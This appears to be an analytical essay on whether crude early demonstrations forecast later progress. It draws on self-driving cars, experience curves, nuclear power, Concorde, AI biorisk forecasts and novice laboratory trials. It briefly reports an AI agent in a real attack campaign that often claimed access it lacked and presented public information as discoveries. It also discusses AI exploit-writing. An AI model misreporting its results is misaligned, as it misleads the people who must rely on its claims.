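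Fast progress in the races led to confident forecasts. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would experience self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a ride service using cars without steering wheels by 2021, and Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 Musk predicted a million driverless taxis for the following year. Ford and Musk both missed their dates.

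Pomerleau's forecasts were more accurate. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015), he recalled that in 1995 his team had expected fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years, and he said it was probably still five or ten years from the market. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020, in a few suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. The team's 1995 forecast was therefore at least five years too early, while his 2015 forecast was about right if a service in one small area counts.

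### Scale and safety in 2026

By September 2026, Waymo was open to the public in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Bloomberg's estimates of its fleet, listed by region in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), add up to at least 3,600 cars. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million rides in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier.

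The cars appear to be much safer than human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a comparison over 7.1 million miles, in which Waymo's rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% below the human rate and its rate of police-reported crashes was 55% below. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for the general driving population and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety systems. Waymo employees wrote or co-wrote both comparisons, but the data came from crash reports that companies have to file and claims that insurers recorded.

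It is less clear that the service can pay for itself. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the division of Google's parent company that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. The division has other businesses, so Waymo's own loss is unknown. One source of expense may be driving without passengers, which made up 47.9% of Waymo's California miles that quarter, according to Hubbard's figures. Thirty-one years after the drive to San Diego, the technology is reliable where it operates but has not been shown to be cheap.

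### What took the time

Most driving is routine, and computers learned to handle the routine part early. In 2015 a car from the supplier Delphi drove 3,400 miles across the US and steered itself 99% of the way. Unlike the 1995 minivan, it also controlled its own speed. People still took over in very tricky situations, such as construction zones, according to *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip* (Durbin, 2015). Each of these situations is rare, but there are too many kinds for engineers to list in advance.

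Developers also could not learn from failure as freely as a program searching for exploits can, because one bad error could end a project whose cars had driven millions of miles. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Uber stopped its road tests for months and later sold the project. In 2023 a car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year.

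Regulation contributed to the delay but probably wasn't its main cause. Arizona placed few restrictions on driverless cars from 2015, yet the first public service there took another five years. California has been slower. Its regulator didn't approve Waymo's expansion into Sacramento and San Diego until August 2026.

Some evidence can come only from driving many miles on real roads. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate at 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Even a fleet with no fatal crashes would have to drive about 210 to 270 million miles before we could be 95% confident that its fatal crash rate was lower than the human rate. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, and *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reports that it had passed 300 million by October. Engineers can use simulation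 to produce more examples of the rare situations they already know about, but not to learn how often situations they haven't thought of occur.

Waymo's remote staff still assisted its cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about once every 200 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. These workers mostly give guidance when a car has stopped or is hesitating, so one person can help many cars, whereas the 1995 minivan needed someone in the driver's seat at all times.

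### Karpathy's march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on AI for self-driving until 2022, explained the delay in general terms as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, 99% is two nines, 99.9% is three, and each additional nine takes about as much work as the one before. He said the team got through perhaps two or three nines in his five years at Tesla.

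If q is the failure rate, the number of nines is

n = −log₁₀(q),

and Karpathy's claim is that total work grows in proportion to n. A demonstration at 90% is then one fifth of the way to 99.999%, although it seems to have only a tenth of the task left.

We can apply this roughly to the 1995 drive. People steered for 52 of the 2,849 miles, or 1.8%, which gives the minivan a reliability of 1.7 nines per mile. Human drivers have a fatal crash about once in 80 million miles, or 7.9 nines. By this measure, the minivan was less than a quarter of the way to matching human drivers, even though it had steered itself for 98% of the distance. At two or three nines every five years, the remaining six would take 10 to 15 years, and Google's project took 11 years to reach a public service. The fit is partly luck, because the first figure counts miles that people steered and the second counts fatal crashes.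 Most of the miles that people steered would not have ended in a crash, let alone a fatal one, if the minivan had kept steering.

Nobody has measured how much work each additional nine of reliability takes. Later nines may be harder, because a failure that happens once in a million miles takes ten times as much driving to observe as one that happens once in 100,000. The work per nine can stay constant only if the fleet, or a good substitute for it, grows tenfold with each nine.

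Karpathy recalled thinking the technology was very close after a faultless ride in one of Google's cars around 2014. One perfect ride is weak evidence of reliability. If a car drives 30 miles without an error, we can be 95% confident only that it makes fewer than about one error every ten miles.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that such delays add some years but don't change where the technology ends up. The history of self-driving cars supports both points. A city that had stopped building car parks in 2012 would have acted far too soon. Still, someone who dismissed the idea in 2015 because of the missed forecasts was wrong within a decade.

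### Wright's law

Self-driving is a single case, and a forecaster would like to know how often older technologies became cheap. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that aeroplanes cost less to build as manufacturers gained experience. Under what is now called Wright's law, unit cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output (everything produced so far) doubles:

C = C₁ · (x / x₁)^(−b),

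where C₁ is the cost when cumulative output was x₁, C is the cost when it has grown to x, and b measures how fast costs fall. Each doubling multiplies cost by 2^(−b).

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates the exponent b at 0.38 for solar panels, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 23%. If a manufacturer's 100th unit costs $1,000, the 200th would cost $768, the 400th $590, and the 102,400th, after ten doublings, about $72. The estimate for wind turbines is 0.071, so each doubling cuts the cost by only 5%, and the 102,400th unit would still cost $611.

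The first few doublings of cumulative output after a demonstration are quick because so few units exist, but the law doesn't predict when doublings will happen. Cumulative output of solar panels doubled about every 2.2 years, so a 23% fall in cost per doubling meant a fall of 11% a year. If nobody buys a product, its output doesn't keep doubling, and its cost may stay high however steep its curve would have been. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that causation also runs the other way, since lower prices lead people to buy more.

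They tested Wright's law on 51 products against the simpler rule that cost falls by the same percentage every year. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though they gave it the true figures for future output, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. Output of most of the products had grown at a fairly steady rate, which makes the two rules' forecasts nearly the same.

### Forecast errors over twenty years

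Farmer and Lafond (2015) had already tested the simpler rule thoroughly in *How predictable is technological progress?* They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including many industrial chemicals as well as transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each one, they repeatedly picked a past date, estimated the trend from the previous six years, and compared its continuation with actual costs. This produced 6,391 forecasts for up to 20 years ahead.

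They assumed that the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock, and that the shocks accumulate. If K is the typical size of a shock and the trend comes from m yearly changes, then

expected squared error after t years = K² · (t + t² / m).

The first term comes from new shocks after the forecast date. The second comes from misjudging the trend, and it grows faster because the same mistake repeats every year. With m = 5, the bracket is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty. The typical error in the logarithm is therefore five times as large after ten years as after one, and nine times as large after twenty.

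The actual errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because one year's shock tended to carry over into the next. At long horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast. For solar panels, which had been getting about 10% cheaper each year, Farmer and Lafond gave a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013.

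Costs that fell faster were also harder to predict. The fitted relation is K = 0.02 + 0.76s, where s is the yearly fall in the logarithm of cost. For a price that falls fivefold a year, as some AI prices have, s is 1.6 and K would be about 1.2, so a forecast one year ahead would typically be wrong by a factor of nearly four. This extrapolates well beyond the data, because the fastest-falling cost in the sample, that of DNA sequencing, fell by only 57% a year.

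Prices fell much more slowly for most of the 53 technologies. The median decline was about 7% a year, and at that rate a tenfold reduction takes 33 years. Only five technologies had declines of 30% a year or more: transistors, computer memory, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. Even among technologies that did become cheaper, a forecast of a tenfold price drop within a few years would usually have been wrong.

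### Nuclear power

Nuclear and solar power started at almost the same time. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar panels had their first practical use in 1958, on a satellite. By 2013 the price of solar panels had fallen about 2,330-fold, while nuclear electricity in the United States had become two or three times as expensive. For several decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three.

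Construction was the main problem. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that, after adjusting for inflation, American nuclear plants of the 1960s cost roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity, while some later ones cost nearly $11,000. Construction times grew from four or five years to 12 or more.

Researchers disagree about how general the rise in nuclear construction costs was. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) gathered costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors built worldwide. They found that costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States, and fell in South Korea. They concluded that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

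*A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) argues that the same data show costs rising after 1970 everywhere except South Korea, whose figures came from the country's nuclear utility without an independent audit. The original comparison also left out interest, which adds a lot to the cost of a plant that takes ten years to build.

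China has since provided a second exception. Liu, He and colleagues found in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* (2025) that construction costs there had halved since 2000, again excluding interest. They credit standard designs, domestic suppliers and stable policy. Rising costs are therefore not inevitable, but even in the best large programme costs took twenty years to halve, compared with about seven for solar panels.

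Koomey and colleagues attribute the difference to production methods. Factories make millions of identical solar panels, whereas local contractors build each reactor on its own site, under local rules. Experience building reactors in one country may therefore be of little help in another.

The early history of nuclear power suggests that demonstrations can be a poor guide to later costs. Costs per kilowatt fell among the small American demonstration reactors of the 1950s and early 1960s, and again among the medium-sized plants that utilities ordered between 1964 and 1967. A forecaster could then have extrapolated from a decade of falling costs. Utilities went on to order much larger plants, and Koomey and colleagues argue that the earlier prices were almost no guide to what those would cost.

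### Supersonic passenger flight

Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, worked well technically from the start. It first flew in 1969, carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. But this successful demonstration never led to cheap supersonic travel.

Air resistance was part of the reason supersonic airliners did not become common after Concorde. Concorde burned roughly as much fuel on an Atlantic crossing as a Boeing 747 that carried about four times as many people, and more manufacturing experience could not have eliminated most of that extra fuel use per passenger. Its sonic boom led the United States to ban civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, which ruled out many of the most valuable routes. Most of the airlines that had reserved aircraft cancelled, and the manufacturers built only 20, including prototypes.

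Concorde production ended at 20 aircraft, a little over four doublings from the first. Even if each doubling had cut construction costs by 20%, the last Concorde would have cost 38% as much to build as the first, and it would have used just as much fuel. Boeing built more than 1,500 of its 747s, which is over ten doublings.

### Technologies that left no cost curve

Because of survivorship bias, databases of cost curves overstate how often a first demonstration leads to a cheap product. People record costs year after year for products that keep selling, while inventions that nobody could sell drop out of the record early. Concorde, for example, is not among Farmer and Lafond's 66 technologies, and could hardly have been, because 20 aircraft don't produce a useful series of yearly prices.

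Farmer and Lafond say they chose technologies mainly by whether data were available, then dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear power, and kept 53. Lafond and colleagues note that their data come from experience curves published by others, not from a representative sample. The tests still measure how well trends continue once a technology is known to be improving. But someone who has just seen a first demonstration doesn't know whether the technology will turn out like the 53 that were kept, the 13 that were dropped, or those that never entered the database.

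The bias could be large. In the database, 53 of 66 technologies (80%) improved significantly. If for each of the 66 there were two others whose makers gave up before anyone collected prices, and none of those got cheaper, the true share would be 27%. Nobody knows how many cases are missing. Lists of famous disappointments have the opposite bias, since people remember Concorde because it worked so well and still failed.

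As with Korzekwa's list of past inventions, a fair sample would have to start from announcements made at the time in newspapers, patents and laboratory reports. It would include projects that ran out of money, and secret projects whose records governments have since released. Researchers would fix the target price and reliability in advance, follow every case for the same number of years, and count abandoned projects as not having reached the target. They would also record how much money people spent on each, to distinguish ideas that failed after a serious effort from ideas that nobody pursued.

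Whether an early demonstration counts as a success would depend on how long afterward someone checked. If the target were driverless rides at ordinary taxi prices without a loss, the 1995 minivan would have counted as a failure after 10 years and after 20. After 31 years, driverless rides would have met the reliability part of the target in 14 cities, but not yet the cost part.

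## How far experts moved their forecasts: the case of biological risk

Forecasters have to decide how far to move their estimates when a demonstration appears, because they can't wait 31 years to learn whether it meant anything. They rarely write that decision down in a form others can check, but biological risk is an exception. Researchers asked specialists how likely a human-caused epidemic was and how much a particular AI test result would change their answer. A model turned out to have reached that result within months. Soon afterwards, a trial examined whether AI models could help beginners in a real laboratory.

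### A fivefold rise

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

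The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. The researchers then asked what the risk would be in 2028 if AI had reached various capabilities by early 2026. In the scenario where a model matched the top team of experts on a virology troubleshooting test, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

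The forecast odds of an epidemic in 2028 rose from about 1:332 to 1:66, a factor of 5.1. The experts therefore gave a lot of weight to a written test. By Bayes' rule, they treated such a score as about five times as likely if there would be an epidemic that year as if there would not.

An update this large makes sense only if the experts thought the result unlikely. The 0.3% has to average over the cases in which a model passes and those in which it doesn't. If the chance of a pass by early 2026 is s, the overall risk is at least s × 1.5%, so s can be at most 20%. The experts' forecasts were consistent with this, since the median respondent didn't expect a model to reach the threshold until after 2030. But when the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio compared models with five teams of virologists, they found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025.

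By their own reasoning, the experts should then have moved to about 1.5%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, provides a rough check. It reports a second survey by the institute, of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, taken after o3 had passed the threshold. Their median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys questioned different groups, and some people in the second may not have known about o3's score. Still, the comparison suggests that people may give a hypothetical result more weight than the same result once it is real.

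### What the virology test measures

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about fixing laboratory work that has gone wrong, and it excludes explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the 279 questions require images, so the report's score for its own model covers only the other 107.

In the format most studies use, a question lists several statements, and an answer is right only if it includes all the true ones and no others. A random guess is right about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% of the time with ten. Human experts average about 22%. METR (2026) notes in a post on the laboratory trial that o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties.

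So a person who asks the model a well-posed question will probably get a better answer than most virologists could give. But in the test, an expert has already noticed the problem, described it in technical terms and listed the possible answers. A beginner would have to notice and describe the problem alone, then judge whether the model's advice was sound and carry it out. SecureBio, which helped develop the test, says in its *2025 in Review* that how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk remains an open question.

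*ABC-Bench* (2026) gives AI agents tasks closer to real work, with many steps that combine biology and programming. The leading models matched or exceeded experts on these too. OpenAI's o4-mini also wrote instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully. Robots could eventually replace some of the manual skill that beginners lack, but this was a crude demonstration in a single laboratory.

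### Beginners on paper

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beginners could use the information in the models. Fifty-seven people without biology training worked on eight sets of written and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had AI models and the internet, and others had only the internet.

The headline result, that AI made beginners 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds. Adjusted accuracy rose about 3.4-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. On the virology test, beginners scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it.

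Beginners with AI therefore beat the experts' score of 22.2%, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI. The written tests also had just ten beginners, who alternated between working with and without AI in a non-random order. The models often scored higher alone than the beginners did with their help, so the human was the weaker part of the team on those tests even though all the work was on a screen.

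### Beginners in the laboratory

The largest trial of laboratory work took place in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Active Site, a nonprofit, randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters. These models included o3, which had already matched the top team of virologists on a written test.

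The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked without guidance. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks, and AI made no detectable difference:

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed all core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
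| Success rate planners had assumed | 40.4% | 18.8% |

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. By a rough calculation, the observed split of the nine successes is about 2.4 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the odds, which is weak evidence against a substantial effect.

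Other measures favoured AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more of its members completed the step. The researchers also pooled the results in a model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

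Earlier laboratory trials were too small to provide much evidence. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an Anthropic trial with eight people, which found no evidence that AI helped, and a pilot with ten, in which the AI group did somewhat better. It also lists two 2024 studies of written planning tasks, which found no significant effect, and a later trial on such tasks in which Claude Opus 4 improved results 2.53-fold. Anthropic took its planning trials into account when it decided to apply stricter safeguards to that model.

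### Why paper and bench gave different answers

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain from practice and find hard to put into words. A model that communicates in text may not be able to pass it on. This explanation fits a result from Active Site's trial, in which both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio researchers Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the barrier is weaker than it sounds because “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. Beginners can learn simple manual techniques within weeks, while learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. The trial's results partly support both sides. More than half of each group succeeded at one task that planners had expected to be hard because it relied on tacit knowledge.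 But after 156 hours in the laboratory, more than nine in ten participants hadn't completed all the core tasks.

Bad advice was another cause. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report what SecureBio and the research organisation RAND found when they went through the AI group's conversations and notebooks. One task began with a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 participants as having got it right, of whom only 12 went on to complete the task, or 21%. That made manual skill look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had actually used a plan that could have worked, which raises the success rate for the manual part to as much as 41%. (Participants who planned well may also have been better with their hands, so the others might have done worse than this.)

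2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they handle badly worded questions better. Companies build safety margins into their frameworks to allow for later gains like these. A repeat of the trial might therefore find a larger effect, though 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan in the original trial still failed.

Beginners also struggled to use the models well. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, and on the one task where the researchers could test it, those who used AI more didn't do better. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners, unlike experts, often can't spot a wrong answer and ask a better question.

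The trial tested beginners, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to bridge gaps in their knowledge. These people already have bench skills, so a null result for beginners is a poor guide to how much AI would help them. In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and didn't require anyone to join the steps into a complete project.

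### What the forecasters made of the trial

Before Active Site had results, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to predict them. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, with 8% and 16%. The forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the work was for beginners, but they may have been right about the relative effect of AI, because their predicted ratio of 2.25 between the groups lies inside the trial's confidence interval.

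Three months later, 65 of them saw the results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it alone and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The two surveys also included several hypothetical results, which can be put on the same scale:

| What forecasters learned or assumed | Risk before | Risk after | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
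| Assumed: AI matches the top team on the virology test | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5.1 |
| Assumed: AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 0.3% | 1.25% | 4.2 |
| Assumed: half of participants in a new trial complete the core tasks | 0.3% | 1.3% | 4.4 |
| Assumed: 25% complete them with AI and 5% without | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.3 |
| Learned: 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.67 |

The modest reduction in response to the real trial looks reasonable, because the evidence was weak and concerned only one of the things an attacker would need.

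The forecasts in the first two rows, both from the 2025 study, are harder to defend. The first row describes a test score that is at best a sign of the ability to make a virus, and the second describes the ability itself, yet the experts gave the score slightly more weight. The difference may be chance, since these are medians of small groups, but even equal weights would mean that the experts treated a good score as almost proof of practical ability. One possible defence is that they took the score as a sign that AI could help trained biologists too. Active Site's trial suggests that, at least for beginners, the score deserved less weight than the experts gave it.

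Forecasters may since have relied too heavily on the trial. They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if Active Site repeated it in 2026 with newer models, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%. That range is narrow, given that the forecasts were based largely on four successes and that the newer models no longer make some of the mistakes that held people back.

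The experts in the 2025 study also thought safeguards could matter nearly as much as capabilities. In the influenza scenario, their median forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies stopped users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

### Are forecasters usually too slow?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts about AI capabilities with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months ahead generally took between six and 18 months.

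Some of the misses were large. Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but they passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026.

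Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read low scores too literally. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, and on a steady trend the same advance later takes a model from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. Someone who makes this mistake will dismiss a crude demonstration because its success rate is tiny.

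These misses don't prove a permanent bias. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and some of those he scored were his own. Benchmark scores and revenue also tend to rise together, so a single unexpected acceleration can make a dozen forecasts wrong at once. A forecaster who considered the slower trend plausible in early 2025 may have been more unlucky than unreasonable. But the virology forecasts erred in the same direction, by more than five years, and an observer who had adjusted both sets of forecasts to expect faster progress would have done better on both.

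The correction shouldn't carry over automatically to forecasts of harm. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. The biology forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a test, but they overestimated what beginners could do with it in a laboratory. Whether a high score leads to an epidemic also depends on a person's intentions, skills and materials, and on the safeguards that others put in place. Faster progress on the test doesn't affect all of these equally.

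Experience will not soon show whether 0.3% or 1.5% was the better forecast. A year without an epidemic has a probability of 99.7% under the lower forecast and 98.5% under the higher one, so it favours the lower by a ratio of only 1.012. It would take about 133 such years to favour the lower forecast by five to one, the weight the experts gave to a single test score.

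## What separates fast cases from slow ones

Testing the biology forecasts against real epidemics would take more than a century, but several other crude demonstrations are old enough to compare.

| First demonstration | Cost or success rate | What was crude | Later result | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles: pooled contest entries, 2020 | 49% solved by at least one entry | Many separate search programs | First single system to solve half, 2024 | 4 years |
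| ARC puzzles: o3 preview, December 2024 | 87.5%, $4,560 a puzzle | 1,024 samples per puzzle | 89%, $0.02 a puzzle | 19 months |
| Programming contests: AlphaCode, February 2022 | Middle of the field | Up to a million drafts per problem | Same level with about 100 drafts | 22 months |
| Firefox exploits: Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 0.8%, about $2,000 per success | Rare success, protections removed | 72.4% on the same test | 2 months |
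| Software tasks: GPT-4, March 2023 | 50% on five-minute tasks | Short tasks only | 50% on tasks of about a week | 3½ years |
| Personal assistants: Auto-GPT, March 2023 | Rarely finished anything | Repeated the same steps | Assistants on sale, reliability unproven | 3½ years |
| Virology: o3, April 2025 | Matched the best expert team | Written test only | No detectable help to beginners in a laboratory | A few months |
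| Self-driving: minivan, July 1995 | 98.2% of miles | A person worked the pedals and watched the road | Public driverless service, October 2020 | 25 years |
| Supersonic flight: Concorde, 1976 | About four times a 747's fuel per passenger | Fuel use | Withdrawn in 2003, never cheap | 27 years |

The o3, AlphaCode, Firefox and software cases were fast. The pooled ARC entries, personal assistants, self-driving and Concorde were slow. Virology is too recent to classify.

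### Automatic checks

In each of the fast cases, a program could check whether an attempt had worked. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks quality, and solutions to the same problem can be ranked. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Karpathy says a model can practise a task if it can start afresh, make many attempts and get a score for each.

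Wei supports his rule by pointing out that AI has solved most benchmarks. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as he notes, tests that are hard to score rarely become popular. Comparing similar models on different work is more informative. Software agents and personal assistants both started from GPT-4 in March 2023, but three and a half years later, unlike with software agents, no one had yet measured the assistants' progress or shown that they were reliable.

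*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, finds the same divide within software. Models do well when there is a test to run or a crash to reproduce, but are less reliable at work such as writing documentation, where a reader may not notice mistakes.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, measured progress on open-ended work that people have to judge. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 assessments of AI output on text-based tasks. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70%. The failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, so at that pace it would take 11 to 14 years to fall from 30% to 1%. On the Firefox test, the failure rate fell from 27.6% to 2% in five months. (The comparison is rough, because the Firefox test mostly measured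 work on two flaws, whereas the survey covered thousands of tasks.)

A check isn't enough by itself, though. The 2020 ARC entries had one, but progress was slow because the search programs did not learn from their successes.

### Failures that cost little

A crash is easy to recognise, so self-driving has a reliable check of a sort, but engineers can't use it freely because a failure can kill someone. In laboratory biology, by contrast, most failed experiments harm nobody but take a long time. A thousand week-long attempts would occupy one person for 19 years.

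When failed attempts have few consequences, checks are usually automatic too, since a program that can score an attempt can often run it on a harmless copy. This makes it hard to say which matters more. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes a real attack campaign in which an AI agent could fail and try again with few consequences, but people had to check its claims. The agent often claimed access it didn't have or presented public information as a discovery, and the checking slowed the campaign.

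### Computation, missing skill and human help

The o3 preview was crude mainly because it used so much computation. The 1995 minivan needed a person on board, and no amount of extra computation would have changed that.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency, the useful output per unit of computation on tasks AI can already do, from capability, which determines what share of tasks it can do at all. Price data measure efficiency. The share is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of tasks or a record of which ones AI can do, so the paper infers it from time horizons. The price trends apply to a demonstration that is crude only in its use of computation, since AI can already do the task, but not to one in which a person has to do an essential step.

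The wait can be short even when the missing part is skill rather than computation. People had to guide Opus 4.6 through an exploit for FreeBSD, and about two months later Mythos Preview wrote one by itself. Developers were already improving the missing skill for other reasons. Concorde's obstacle was air resistance, which building more of the planes could not have removed. Whether anyone is already improving the missing part seems to matter more than whether that part is computation or skill.

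### Help from general progress

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared rates of improvement in several fields. The time horizon doubled about every three months on mathematics contest questions, but only about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. A thousandfold improvement takes ten doublings, which is two and a half years at the faster rate and almost 17 at the slower one.

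A low starting point did not mean slow growth. When models had to operate a computer through its screen or a web browser, their time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning, but grew at a similar rate. The gap put computer use about two years behind. METR cautions that benchmarks are easier to improve on than real tasks, and that people may tend to build them for fields where progress is about to happen.

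*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that companies have commercial reasons to improve AI's coding ability, and those improvements also help attackers. Self-driving companies, by contrast, had to pay for their own fleets and collect their own data. ARC is harder to interpret because models improved generally while developers also worked on the test specifically.

### Realistic settings and resistance

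In programming contests and ARC puzzles, the test is the whole task, so success doesn't have to transfer to another setting. Firefox exploits quickly became frequent, but only in a test that left out the browser's sandbox. In self-driving, a large part of the remaining work was handling the differences between highways and construction zones. METR compares an agent's time horizon to what a new hire or outside contractor could do without knowing the organisation, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do a day of an established employee's work.

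Defenders can also make a task harder after the demonstration. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides society's responses into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. For an exploit, these might mean prosecuting attackers, fixing the flaw and restoring data from a backup.

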